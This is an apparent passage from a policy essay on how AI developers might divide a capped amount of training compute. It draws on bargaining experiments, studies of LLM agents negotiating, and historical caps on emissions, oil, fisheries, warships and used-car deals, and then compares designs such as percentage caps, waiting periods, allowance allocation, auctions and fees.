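Developers may delegate some of this bargaining to their own AI models, and 2026 experiments suggest that such agents fail in different ways from people. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) reports 9,840 negotiations between language models, in which a buyer with private information about demand bargained with a seller over a quantity and a payment. The models reached agreement 98.9% of the time, but they took 2.98 rounds on average when theory predicted 1.25. At the experiment's discount rates, this delay reduced the available surplus by 21–34%. The weakest models also accepted loss-making contracts in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with at most 0.6% for stronger ones. The patience assigned to each side explained 90% of the variation in shares produced by the experimental design, so a company could improve its terms by instructing its agent to appear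 patient. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) examines the effect of disclosure on ten models. In one game, a buyer and seller agent either learned only that a profitable price existed or also learned each other's exact value and cost. With exact figures and six messages, agents running Grok 4.7 raised their agreement rate from 80% to 100%, but sellers who moved first took 98.7% of the gains. Claude Opus 5.5 agents divided the gains almost equally under the same conditions. A high agreement rate is therefore poor evidence that software would divide a cap fairly, and a regulator may do better to confirm that a mutually profitable deal is possible than to reveal every developer's costs. Both experiments gave the agents clear payoffs, but a company deciding how much a training run is worth wouldn't have them.

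### How far the results apply to AI companies

Some of these patterns recur under quite different rules. Larger hidden surpluses led to more deals in California and Taiwan, and earlier researchers saw a similar pattern when the informed player made a single final offer. People were drawn to equal splits whether or not they knew the amount being divided. Most agreements also came just before the deadline, both in Roth's experiments with full information and in work by Simon Gächter and Arno Riedl on claims that couldn't all be met in full. More than half of the Californian deals came in the last two seconds. Developers facing a legal deadline for dividing a cap would probably also settle late, so missing an early target wouldn't mean the talks had failed.

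The failure rates are much less consistent. They ranged from 8% in the easiest lottery-ticket condition to 58% for a hidden $1 pie, so none of them reliably predicts how often AI companies would fail to agree. Developers would have months to bargain instead of ten seconds, and staff to check their calculations. That should prevent some simple mistakes, and the Californian players agreed slightly more often in the second half of their session. But more time allows more bluffing, and a company whose investors expect it to win may refuse terms that a student would take.

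Even the high-stakes session in Taiwan, which raised the largest pie from 90 to 450 New Taiwan dollars, involved tiny sums compared with the cost of a training run. A student who turns down a few dollars to punish an unfair offer might not turn down billions. But a company's executives could still care about equal treatment if they had to defend the division of compute caps to employees, shareholders or a government.

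The hidden-pie experiments also leave out much of what makes a cap hard to divide. Partners changed every round, so a player couldn't give way now in return for a better share later. Only two people had to agree, whereas a cap might need the consent of five developers, any of which could hold out. Any deal was better for the pair than none, so the experiments don't test whether people can recognise when restraint costs are too high for an agreement to be worthwhile.

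Perhaps the largest difference is that an opponent's winnings did a player no further harm once they had divided the money, whereas a rival's compute can harm a developer. *It's My Turn . . . Please, After You* (Kaplan and Ruffle, 2004) builds this kind of harm into a game in which each player chooses whether to enter or stay out. Entering always benefits the player who enters, but it hurts the other so much that the pair does best when only the player who values entry more enters. Each player's value is private, so players who meet repeatedly can cooperate either by taking turns or by entering only when their own value is high. These two strategies correspond to the fixed turns and the claims of urgency described earlier for a compute cap.

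## Evidence from other capped resources: emissions, oil, fish and warships

Governments and cartels have often divided a capped quantity among rivals, with far higher stakes than in any laboratory experiment. Some of these caps had features that are dangerous in theory, such as allowances based on forecasts or rewards for past use, so their records show how companies and countries respond in practice. A large study of used-car dealers also measures how often professional negotiators miss a worthwhile deal.

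### Emissions: did private forecasts inflate the cap?

The European Union started its emissions trading system in 2005 with a three-year trial. Power stations and factories had to hand in one tradable allowance for every tonne of carbon dioxide they emitted. National governments decided how many allowances their own industries needed, largely from projections of future emissions, and gave nearly all of them away. Companies knew more than anyone else about their own plans, and they gained from high projections, as did governments that wanted to protect their industries.

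Nobody knew how scarce allowances were until countries began to announce their 2005 emissions in April 2006. An allowance cost €29.20 at the close on Monday, April 24, and an editorial in a trade newsletter had just argued that the price was still too low. On Tuesday, the Netherlands and the Czech Republic announced emissions 7% and 15% below their allowances. Other countries followed, and by Friday the price had fallen 54% to €13.35, according to Ellerman and Buchner (2006) in *Over-Allocation or Abatement?* They point out that the American market in sulphur dioxide allowances had a similar shock when its first auction revealed less demand than traders expected.

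The full data showed 2,087.9 million allowances for 2005 and 2,006.6 million tonnes of emissions, a surplus of 3.9%. In 17 of the 23 countries with data, industry as a whole had more allowances than it needed. Lithuania's surplus was 51% and Poland's about 13%, while British companies were short by 18%.

A surplus doesn't prove that anyone inflated a forecast, because companies may have cut their emissions. They had a good reason to do so when allowances cost more than €20, since they could sell the ones they didn't use. Ellerman and Buchner define over-allocation as giving out allowances for more than companies would have emitted without the trading system. By this definition, the EU as a whole over-allocated only if companies cut their emissions by less than the surplus of 81.3 million tonnes.

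Some national figures also have innocent explanations. Denmark issued 40% of its three-year total of allowances in the first year. If it had issued a third, its surplus would have been about 15% instead of 29%. Ellerman and Buchner consider over-allocation evident in Lithuania, where only three installations were short of allowances. They can't say how large the over-allocation was, because the economy may have grown less than expected. Britain's shortage could partly reflect an unexpected rise in gas prices.

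The surplus continued in 2006, which makes it harder to blame on one unusual year. Energy Risk's *Is the EU ETS working?* put it at more than 60 million allowances, even though emissions had risen by about 1%, and attributed it more to generous allocation than to cuts by companies. Ellerman and Buchner's *Over-allocation or abatement?* (2008), a later version of their study, reported that emissions over both years were about 3% below allowances. The economist Michael Grubb blamed faulty methods, corporate lobbying and the power of national governments to give free allowances to companies at home. In EWEA's *Emissions trading scheme flawed allocation process exposed* (2007), he compared this to letting every country print euros. EWEA, a wind-power association, was campaigning for auctions, but Grubb's explanation fits the pattern of surpluses. The evidence is fairly strong that governments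 were too generous, but weaker that companies deceived them, because a government that wanted a high forecast could have been too generous without being deceived.

A regulator that based compute allowances on developers' plans would depend on the same kind of forecast, and a government might favour its own country's developers in the same way. The errors would probably be much larger, because compute changes much faster than emissions. By Epoch AI's estimates, OpenAI's compute grew about 4.5-fold in 2025. A forecast that had the right growth rate but was three months early would have overstated the company's compute by almost half. In the EU, an error of about 4% was enough to halve the carbon price. The EU scheme also covered more than 10,000 installations and had an active market that reacted within days. Five developers might trade allowances too rarely for the price to show that a cap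 was too loose.

### Oil: did claims follow the rule?

The Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC) limits its members' oil production to keep prices up. In the 1980s, its members argued over how to divide the total into national quotas. One factor was the size of each country's reserves, meaning the oil it could still profitably extract. Each government published its own figure, which outsiders had no good way to check.

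The United Arab Emirates, Iran, Iraq, Kuwait and Saudi Arabia then raised their reported reserves by a total of 237 billion barrels between 1984 and 1988. That total comes from *Market gives OPEC opportunity to improve oil reserves data* (Oil & Gas Journal, 2005) by Ali Hussain, who had worked in OPEC's economics and finance department until 1986.

The next table uses figures from Resilience's *Further Reflections on Middle East Reserves*, an article by the Association for the Study of Peak Oil, which warned that world oil production would soon decline. The table shows larger increases for Iran and Iraq than Hussain's data. Abu Dhabi is the emirate that holds most of the United Arab Emirates' oil.

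| Producer | Reserves before, billion barrels | Reserves after, billion barrels | Share of the five before | Share of the five after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | 170 | 258 | 47% | 41% |
| Kuwait | 64 | 92 | 18% | 14% |
| Iran | 49 | 93 | 14% | 15% |
| Iraq | 47 | 100 | 13% | 16% |
| Abu Dhabi | 31 | 92 | 9% | 14% |

Kuwait announced new reserves of 92 billion barrels. Abu Dhabi then reported the same amount, Iran 93 billion and Iraq 100 billion. Geology alone is unlikely to explain why these totals were so close. If quotas had depended only on reserves, Kuwait would have lost overall, despite being one of the first to raise its figure, because its rivals raised theirs by more. The proportional rule for claims problems encourages the same mutual exaggeration.

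But the new figures may have been accurate. Foreign companies had run most of these fields until the 1970s and had little reason to publish high estimates, so the national companies that replaced them may have been correcting figures that were too low. Better extraction methods also let a country count more of a field's oil as reserves. Tippee, in *OPEC's reserves reflect politics*, argued that tying quotas to reserves encourages members to inflate them, but he also thought the reported reserves included a lot of real oil. Independent estimates don't settle whether the figures were inflated. Oil & Gas Journal's *OPEC's evolving role* describes a gap of 250 billion barrels between OPEC's reported reserves and an estimate by the geologist Colin Campbell, but Campbell founded the peak-oil association, so his estimate isn't a neutral check.

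The reserve figures reported after the increases are harder to explain as corrections. Kuwait reported reserves of 96.5 billion barrels every year from 1991 to 2002, while pumping almost 8 billion. Saudi Arabia's figure stayed near 261 billion from 1991 to 1997, while it pumped 21 billion. For these figures to be accurate, new discoveries and better estimates would have had to replace production almost barrel for barrel. Officials may not have updated the numbers, but that would also suggest the numbers weren't careful measurements.

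Hussain called the pursuit of quotas only "one of the explanations", which seems suitably cautious. The dates are also uncertain, as the Christian Science Monitor's *Does OPEC really have 80 percent of the world's oil?*, which uses American government data, places several of the jumps a year or two later than Hussain does. Still, the incentive, the timing and the matching totals together make it likely that the rule affected the claims. Tippee saw signs of the same rivalry after the 2008 recession, when OPEC was restricting production again and Iraq, which had no quota at the time, was preparing to expand.

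OPEC members didn't always keep to the quotas they won. Before 1990, Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates together exceeded theirs by about a million barrels a day, according to MERIP's *OPEC Since the Gulf War* (1992).

Like an oil reserve, a planned training run is visible only to its owner, who can easily exaggerate its size. A developer's chips are much easier to verify than oil underground, because they use electricity and come from a few suppliers. A regulator could therefore avoid OPEC's problem by basing allowances on chips or past training instead of plans. But developers could then seek larger allowances by buying more chips or training more before the regulator counts.

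### Fish: did expected grandfathering speed up use?

Many fisheries now divide a yearly catch limit into individual transferable quotas, which boat owners can trade. Most based the first quotas at least partly on past catches. An owner who expects this has a reason to catch more before the quotas begin.

Two kinds of clam off the American Atlantic coast provide an unusually good comparison. Brandt (2005), in *A Tale of Two Clams*, studied surf clams and ocean quahogs, which boats harvest with similar equipment and which both came under individual quotas in 1990. During the negotiations from 1985 to 1989, people in the industry generally expected quotas only for surf clams, and they knew that each boat's catch history would count. Regulators had stopped issuing licences in 1979, but some owners had idle licensed boats and could build a catch history by sending them out again.

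| Period | Median number of boats catching surf clams | Productivity index, surf clams | Productivity index, quahogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980–84, before the talks | 119 | 1.071 | 1.022 |
| 1985–89, during the talks | 138 | 1.012 | 1.009 |
| 1990–95, under quotas | 56 | 1.102 | 1.046 |

The surf-clam fleet grew during the talks, then shrank by more than half once owners could trade quotas separately from boats. Productivity, measured by an index that compares the catch with boats, labour and other inputs, fell during the talks by 5.5% for surf clams and by little more than 1% for quahogs. Brandt attributes the difference to owners who brought back boats they needed only for the catch record.

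The strategy could work. The UN Food and Agriculture Organization reports that the formula for most surf-clam boats relied mainly on their average catch from 1979 to 1988, a period that included most of the negotiations.

Brandt's explanation is plausible, but other causes may have contributed. Regulators cut the hours each boat could spend catching surf clams by 28% from 1980 to 1982 and by another 88% from 1983 to 1986. An owner who can use each boat for only a few hours has a reason to send out a second one, whether or not quotas are coming. Similarly, a witness told Canada's parliamentary fisheries committee that he thought lobster boat owners had invested to catch as much as possible, not because they were worried about quotas, according to a transcript on openparliament.ca.

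The productivity figures are also noisy. In the early 1980s, the standard deviation of annual surf-clam productivity was 0.18, three times the later fall. The return of idle boats and their rapid retirement after 1990 are better evidence than the productivity index, because a rule that rewarded each boat's history would produce this pattern.

The rush to build catch history did little harm to the clams, because an annual limit already held the total catch roughly steady. The main harm was a larger fleet than the catch required. AI developers have no such limit while they negotiate. If they expected past training to earn them a larger share of a cap, any extra training they did to build a record would add to the risks the cap was supposed to reduce. This extra training would also be hard to detect, because their compute is growing quickly for other reasons.

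Brandt recommends setting a control date, preferably before the talks begin, after which catches no longer count. This suits a fishery where total catches barely change from year to year. Among AI developers, even a year-old record could describe a very different industry, as Anthropic's gain on OpenAI during 2025 suggests.

### Warships: what did private information decide?

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were spending heavily on battleships, and each feared falling behind if it stopped alone. In November 1921, they met France and Italy in Washington to negotiate a limit on capital ships, the largest warships. Japan asked for 7 tons for every 10 tons allowed to each of the American and British navies. The Americans wanted Japan to accept 6.

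On November 28, Japan's government privately telegraphed its delegation that it would accept 6 rather than risk a clash with the United States, with instructions to give way only if pressed. Herbert Yardley's secret codebreaking office in New York had decoded the message by December 2, according to *The Many Lives of Herbert O. Yardley*, a history from the US National Security Agency. Charles Evans Hughes, the US secretary of state, then knew he only had to keep pressing, and Japan accepted his terms about a week later.

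According to EBSCO, the final limits were 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. Japan would have had 367,500 tons at the ratio it had asked for. The 52,500-ton difference equals one and a half battleships of the largest size the treaty allowed. Japan might have won that difference as an information rent if its position had stayed secret, but it could no longer hold out once the Americans had read the telegram.

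The codebreakers deserve only part of the credit, because Japan's minimum was low for other reasons. Costlow (2022), in *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary*, emphasises how much weapons production capacity matters in such talks. Japan would have struggled to keep up with American shipyards in an unlimited race, so its disagreement point was poor. The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* explains that the head of Japan's delegation, Katō Tomosaburō, also saw that a treaty would shrink the American fleet and make it less of a threat. The treaty also stopped the United States and Britain from strengthening many of their Pacific bases, which Japan wanted.

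Hughes might therefore have reached the same ratio without the telegram, but at a greater risk of pushing Japan too far. The telegram probably mattered most because it removed that risk. Hughes knew exactly how much to demand, unlike the uninformed state in Fearon's model of war.

The treaty also had to deal with ships that were nearly finished. It required the three largest navies to dispose of all capital ships, built or under construction, that it didn't specifically allow them to keep. But the United States could complete two more ships if it then gave up two older ones, and Britain could build two new ones (*Treaty Between the Five Powers Concerning the Limitation of Naval Armament*, 1922, The World and Japan Database). Negotiators kept the main ratio while making exceptions for particular ships. Developers with training runs already under way would probably ask for similar exceptions.

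The five powers signed the treaty on February 6, 1922, but didn't exchange ratifications until August 17, 1923, according to the UK Foreign Office's *Treaty Between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States* (1924). An 18-month delay was tolerable for battleships, but an AI developer could train one or more new generations of models in that time.

The treaty did not limit the number of cruisers, destroyers or submarines, as the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Washington Naval Treaty* notes, and the navies soon began a new race in cruisers. They failed to agree on a limit in 1927. In London in 1930, they agreed on one that extended the 10-to-6 ratio to Japan's larger cruisers. EBSCO describes the anger that followed in Japan, where the chief of the naval general staff resigned and the London agreement probably contributed to an attempt to assassinate the prime minister.

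Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the Washington treaty. Its ambassador wrote in *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State* that his government wanted to end the ratio system and to abolish or strictly limit offensive warships. Japan's delegates walked out of the next naval conference on January 15, 1936, according to the U.S. Naval Institute, and the Washington treaty expired at the end of that year. Japan left partly because it resented the ratio and partly because its politics and its ambitions in Asia had changed greatly since 1922. But a party that has accepted its bare minimum has little to lose by leaving if its prospects improve, as Fearon's model of lopsided deals also implies.

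Of the four capped resources, warships are the closest to frontier AI in two respects. Only five parties had to agree, and each feared what its rivals would do with their shares. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers the naval treaty relevant to a cap on training compute because it set numerical limits on technology that nobody had yet developed. He also expects better data and algorithms to keep improving AI models under such a cap. Developers could shift their efforts to data and algorithms, much as the navies shifted to cruisers.

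The largest difference is how easily rivals could see a violation. A battleship took years to build in a shipyard, so rival navies had time to notice and respond. A developer can switch chips from serving customers to training a model without any change visible from outside.

### Used cars: how often do professionals miss a worthwhile deal?

The Washington conference produced a deal, but one success can't show how often such talks fail. Records of failed talks don't help much either, because they rarely show whether any deal would have benefited both sides. To find that out, a researcher has to estimate what each side privately wanted.

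Larsen (2020), in *The Efficiency of Real-World Bargaining*, did this with about 265,000 negotiations over used cars in the United States. Car dealers buy from other dealers, rental companies and banks at large wholesale auctions. The seller sets a secret minimum price. If the highest bid is lower, the seller and the highest bidder can bargain by exchanging offers.

Larsen used auction bids to estimate how much buyers valued the cars. He estimated sellers' values from their responses to the highest bid, which serves as the first offer. A seller who accepts that offer must value the car at no more than the price, and one who walks away must value it at no less. He could therefore find a range for sellers' values without assuming that anyone followed a particular bargaining strategy.

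About 35% of the negotiations failed. In more than half of these failures, the buyer valued the car more than the seller did, so both could have gained from a sale. These missed deals made up 17–24% of all negotiations. Buyers and sellers lost 17–23% of the possible gains on cars from dealers and 12–20% on cars from rental companies and other large institutions.

The limit that Myerson and Satterthwaite proved explains little of this loss. Larsen calculated what the best possible rule could achieve if it had to give both sides a reason to be honest. That rule would lose only about $9–59 per negotiation compared with a case where neither side had private information, because the deals it missed would be worth little. Actual bargaining fell short of that rule by $377–1,123 on dealers' cars and $223–834 on the others.

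| Source of cars | Share of possible gains lost | Loss compared with the best truthful rule |
|---|---|---|
| Dealers | 17–23% | $377–1,123 |
| Rental companies and other large institutions | 12–20% | $223–834 |

Secrecy may still have caused losses above the $9–59, because people who don't know each other's limits can bluff, misread a bluff or walk away too soon. Larsen's result shows only that much of this harm is avoidable in principle. The best rule is also a demanding standard, since it may be too complicated for real bargainers and depends on everyone knowing how likely each possible value is. Larsen suggests that exchanging offers may itself be an inefficient way to bargain, or that dealers may have settled into poor strategies, but his data don't show which explanation is right.

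The students in the experiments by Camerer and colleagues lost 32% of the available money, a larger share than the car dealers lost. But the dealers' losses were still substantial, even though they bargain regularly as part of their job. Experience and larger stakes therefore don't seem to solve the problem.

Help from a third party may reduce it. *Intermediaries in Bargaining*, by Larsen, Lu and Zhang, examined tens of thousands of used-car negotiations in which a company's employees relayed offers by telephone. The more effective employees were 22% more likely to close a deal than the less effective ones, because they helped buyers and sellers agree sooner rather than persuading people who disagreed to keep talking.

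Like AI developers, car dealers are professionals who know their own limits but not the other side's, but their negotiations are far simpler. Only two parties have to agree, they can settle any difference in cash, and the seller isn't harmed by the buyer having the car. If they fail to agree, the seller can try again at another auction. If five developers were dividing a compute cap, any of them could refuse, and each would worry about what its rivals did with their allowances. Their failure rate could easily be higher than the dealers', and a single failure could leave the whole industry without a cap.

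## Designing the cap: what to limit, who gets the allowances and how claims are checked

If a cap fixes total compute for the whole industry, developers have to negotiate how to divide it, and those talks might fail. A maximum size for any training run, or a maximum percentage of each developer's compute, avoids this negotiation because the same limit applies to everyone. However, a uniform limit can burden one developer far more than another.

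### A limit on each training run

In 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, drafted an international agreement that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) outlines the rest of the plan. Governments would move large groups of chips into monitored data centres, track newly made chips, restrict research that improves general capabilities, and verify one another's compliance. People could keep using existing models.

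Limiting training runs to 10²⁴ operations would stop frontier training. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) puts the most advanced runs close to 10²⁷. At peak speed, the chips OpenAI had at the end of 2025 could perform 10²⁴ operations in about five minutes. The restraint cost would be highest for a developer with a valuable run nearly ready, and the rule would give it nothing in return. A limit just above today's largest runs would instead stop the leader's next run first and let followers catch up.

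Either line would need frequent revision, because better methods reduce the compute needed for a given level of capability. Barnett cites estimates that the requirement falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A run of 10²⁴ operations would therefore match the capability of today's run of 10²⁷ in a little over six years at the slow rate, or about 20 months at the fast rate.

Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, point out that a regulator can estimate a run's compute beforehand, verify it afterwards, and avoid burdening small companies and universities. But because compute is an imprecise guide to harm, they would use a threshold to decide which models need closer scrutiny. A per-run threshold could likewise determine which developers a shared cap covers, while another rule sets how much compute they may use.

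### A percentage of each developer's compute

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project suggested requiring each developer to use at least 70% of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for capabilities research. To avoid arguments over what counts as safety research, developers would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the 25%. A developer that used this safety compute to improve its models would pay for all of it but share the benefits with its rivals. The group would start with a safety minimum of about 5% and raise it once publication seemed to be working.

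*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), a later proposal from the same organisation, would instead put a ceiling on capabilities research. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% ceiling from January 2027 would add a year before the intelligence explosion, a period in which AI rapidly improves its own successors. They think this probably wouldn't be enough to prevent an AI takeover, so they recommend that governments use the year to prepare more lasting rules.

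A rough check gives a somewhat shorter delay. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, again assumes that compute doubles every six months, and adds that quadrupling research compute doubles the speed of research. By Gan's formulas, cutting research from 50% of compute to 15% would lengthen an 18-month takeoff period to 25 months. Cutting it from 64%, the share in Larsen and Dean's example, would lengthen the period to 27 months. Larsen and Dean's cap might start well before the takeoff period, which could explain part of the difference. Gan also takes the 18-month figure from the AI Futures Project, so this isn't an independent check.

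The AI Futures Project argues that a slowdown based on compute would apply to all frontier companies equally. But the same percentage might affect them differently. For example, developer A might have 100 units of compute and use half for capabilities research, while developer B has 40 units and fewer customers, and uses three quarters of its compute for that research.

| | A | B | A's research compute compared with B's |
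|---|---|---|---|
| Research compute before the cap | 50 | 30 | 1.7 times |
| Research compute under a 15% cap | 15 | 6 | 2.5 times |
| Research speed compared with before | 55% | 45% | |

The cap preserves A's advantage in chips and increases its advantage in research. B gives up 80% of its research compute and A gives up 70%. A also has more customers who can use the freed chips, so B probably has the higher restraint cost per unit. If B had been using the same percentage of its compute for research as A, A would have had 2.5 times as much research compute as B both before and after the cap.

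A percentage cap also lets research grow as developers buy chips. If A's compute quadruples in a year, 15% of the new total is 60 units, which is more than the 50 A used for research before the cap but well under the 200 it would have used without one. A could keep raising its research allowance by buying chips, provided it found customers for the other 85% of its compute.

Another drawback, according to the AI Futures Project, is that a constant percentage cap gains most of its extra time while models are still fairly weak. The group would prefer to slow down later, when the danger is greater and better models can help with safety research. How developers use the freed compute also matters. In Gan's model, shifting compute from customers to safety also helps if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is only 25%, reducing it to 14% without delaying capabilities. That is a reason to combine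 a ceiling on compute for capabilities research with a minimum for safety.

### A fixed total

Suppose the regulator fixes the total at 21 units, which is what A and B could use between them on the first day of the 15% cap. After a year in which their compute quadruples, the percentage cap would allow 84 units, but the fixed total would still be 21. By Gan's formulas, a developer held at 15% of its starting compute would need 58 months to complete the takeoff period, compared with 25 under the percentage cap. If its allowance started at that 15% and doubled every year, it would need 34 months.

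A fixed total restricts developers more every month, as they accumulate chips that they can't use for research. A developer that was happy to sign in January might want to leave by December. A published schedule of increases would help developers predict how much research they would give up, and would give them less reason to reopen the talks.

### Amodei's waiting period

Amodei proposes a limit on the use of new models instead of a pause, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable". After training a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities, a developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future frontier models. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait, during which it may use the new model for security and safety research once it has confirmed that internal use is safe, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期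 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

This rule needs no allowances. A and B would wait equally long whatever their size, and neither would have to free any chips. The wait would set back a developer's research by however much the new model would have sped it up, so the burden would fall mainly on developers whose research already relies heavily on AI.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. Those are medians with wide uncertainty, and they generously assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. The estimated delays from the 14-day wait are about two weeks and four weeks, respectively, if Anthropic kept it up throughout the takeoff period.

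By the same modelling, Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continued. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. Still, a measure Amodei considered a substantial sacrifice in the race may have gained very little time, so a regulator shouldn't award extra allowances just because a developer gave up a lot by holding back.

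In a forum post, *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) judge percentage caps to be about as good as waiting periods or slightly better. Ignoring politics, they would use both, because a cap slows research immediately and a waiting period has more lasting benefits.

Each limit also gives developers a different reason for secrecy:

| Limit | Who is likely to lose most | What a developer gains by keeping private |
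|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ operations per run | Developers with a large run nearly ready | How far its training methods have improved |
| 15% for capabilities research | Developers with few customers | Which projects improve capabilities |
| Fixed total | Developers whose compute grows fastest | How much research compute it uses, and any fact that affects its allowance |
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | Developers that rely most on new models for research | When a model finished training and how good it is |

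### Who gets the allowances

If the regulator chooses a fixed total, it has to divide the 21 units. Bornstein and Bedi describe the methods that carbon markets use, including grandfathering, which bases allowances on past records. Which past record the regulator uses matters a great deal, as this table shows.

| Method | A | B | Reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to total compute (100 and 40) | 15 | 6 | 0 |
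| In proportion to past research compute (50 and 30) | 13.1 | 7.9 | 0 |
| Equal shares | 10.5 | 10.5 | 0 |
| Past research compute, after a 10% reserve for entrants | 11.8 | 7.1 | 2.1 |

As in the fisheries, a rule that bases allowances on past compute use would need a control date before the talks, so that developers don't train more to get a larger share.

Bornstein and Bedi object to equal shares because OpenAI, with hundreds of millions of users, would get no more compute than a small company such as Harvey AI, and might have to turn customers away. The objection is reasonable for their own proposal, which caps only inference. But a cap on capabilities research takes no compute from existing customers, so A would have to justify a larger allowance on other grounds, such as the value of its next training run.

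Under the proposal, the preferred way to set allowances is a benchmark, a standard amount of energy per unit of output. A company's allowance equals its output multiplied by the benchmark and by an adjustment factor that is normally 1. If a company performs 100 units of inference and the benchmark is 0.9 units of energy for each, it gets 90 allowances. If it uses only 0.8 units of energy for each, it needs 80 allowances and can sell the other 10. The proposal's main purpose is to let efficient companies profit in this way.

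Benchmarks don't suit a cap on training nearly as well. The obvious output of training is a more capable model, so a benchmark would reward developers for getting more capability from each operation. That would speed up the progress the cap is meant to slow. A company's allowance also rises with its output, so the total isn't fixed unless the regulator keeps lowering the benchmark.

Bornstein and Bedi use a simple model to support trading. A company that uses x units of compute loses 1/xᵏ from imperfect performance and pays a for each unit. Without a cap, it uses (k/a) to the power 1/(k + 1). If it can buy or sell allowances at price b, each unit it uses costs a + b, because it must either buy an allowance or give up the chance to sell one. Its use then falls to (k/(a + b)) to the power 1/(k + 1). With k = 1 and both a and b at 0.01, that is a fall from 10 units to 7.1. The number of free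 allowances the company receives changes its wealth but not its compute use.

In the model, a company could also gain from the cap by selling allowances. With these numbers, any company that received at least 8.3 allowances would be better off than before. A whole industry of identical companies couldn't gain this way, because if each received 8.3, all would want to sell 1.2 and none would want to buy. The price would fall until each company used all 8.3 itself and was slightly worse off than without a cap. The industry's gain has to come from lower danger. The model leaves that out, along with any harm one company's compute does to another.

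An auction would spare the regulator from judging how valuable each run is. Suppose each unit is worth 3 to A, while B values its first 6 units at 4 each and any others at 1. If both bid honestly, the price is 3, and A buys 15 units and B buys 6. The compute is worth 69 to them together, and they pay 63. A gains nothing, so it would have no reason to sign voluntarily.

The regulator could return the auction revenue to the developers. If each received half, A would gain 31.5 and B 37.5. If the regulator had instead given A the same 15 units and B the same 6 for free, A would have gained 45 and B 24. An auction can therefore allocate compute to the developer that values it most, while the refund rule determines how much each one gains. With only a few bidders, though, each could ask for fewer units to push down the price, or bid more to keep units from a rival.

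Letting developers trade free allowances would correct some mistakes in the initial allocation, and the results on shared ownership suggest that trading works best if no developer starts with nearly all the allowances. Bornstein and Bedi argue that small companies could support themselves by selling allowances they don't need. That income might keep a company in business, but a company that sells its training allowances isn't competing at the frontier. A regulator that cares about competition would need to limit the share of total allowances any developer can buy.

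### What smaller developers fear

Smaller companies object that slowing everyone down protects whoever is ahead. David Bellamy of the Institute of Foundation Models, which is backed by the United Arab Emirates, estimates that his institute's model is about six months behind the best. In NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, he said that the developer with the strongest model would dominate the market under an industry-wide freeze. Nick Frosst, co-founder of the Canadian company Cohere, warned that a privately coordinated slowdown would lock in the lead of companies that already have the most compute, capital and distribution. Alvaro Bedoya, a former member of the Federal Trade Commission, said that rivals shut out this way could only sell themselves or close.

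Amodei's proposals come closest to a reply from the leading companies, as they cover only developers at or near the frontier. That answers Cohere's complaint if Cohere falls outside the rules, and a per-run threshold could make clear who is covered. It helps Bellamy less, because a developer six months behind may well count as near the frontier.

Exempting such developers could defeat the cap. If B in the example were exempt from the 15% limit, it would keep 30 units of research compute while A had 15. B could then overtake A, and the most dangerous research would move to a company with no limit. The cap therefore has to cover developers close to the frontier, and their allowances must provide any fair answer to their objection. The example supports that objection, since the equal percentage limit left B further behind in research than before.

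Reserving part of the total would help companies that don't yet have a record. In the table, a 10% reserve is 2.1 units per half-year. If a competitive run needed 5 units, an entrant would have to save its allowances for three half-years or buy more. The reserve would have to be larger, or go to one entrant at a time, to protect competition at the frontier. Bornstein and Bedi's plan has no reserve, although their adjustment factor could favour newcomers.

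### Should the regulator set a quantity or a price?

A government could also charge a fee for each unit of capabilities research and let developers decide how much to do. In 1974, the economist Martin Weitzman worked out when a fee is better than a fixed quantity. If the government knew every developer's restraint costs, a fee and a cap could achieve the same result. When those costs are hidden, a cap fixes the amount of training but leaves the cost of the last unit of restraint uncertain, while a fee does the reverse.

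Suppose each further unit of restraint costs developers 1 more than the previous one. The government expects 6 units to be the best level, because the sixth unit would cost 6 and prevent harm worth 6. But the cost of each unit is equally likely to be 2 higher or 2 lower than expected. A cap produces 6 units of restraint in both cases. Under a fee of 6 per unit, developers stop when the next unit of restraint would cost them more than the fee, so they give up 4 units if costs are high and 8 if costs are low.

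The better choice depends on how quickly the benefit of further restraint declines:

| Fall in benefit with each further unit of restraint | Average loss under the cap | Average loss under the fee |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.6 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 6.4 |

Losses are measured against the level of training that would be best given the true costs. When the benefit changes slowly, a little too much training does little extra harm, and the fee avoids forcing developers into very expensive cuts. The cap is safer when the benefit changes quickly, as it might if slightly more training produced a dangerous new ability.

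Nobody has measured these slopes for AI. But a cap has another advantage, because restraint costs and danger probably rise together. A run that would produce an unusually powerful model is valuable to its developer and risky for everyone else. Under a fee, developers would hold back least on such runs.

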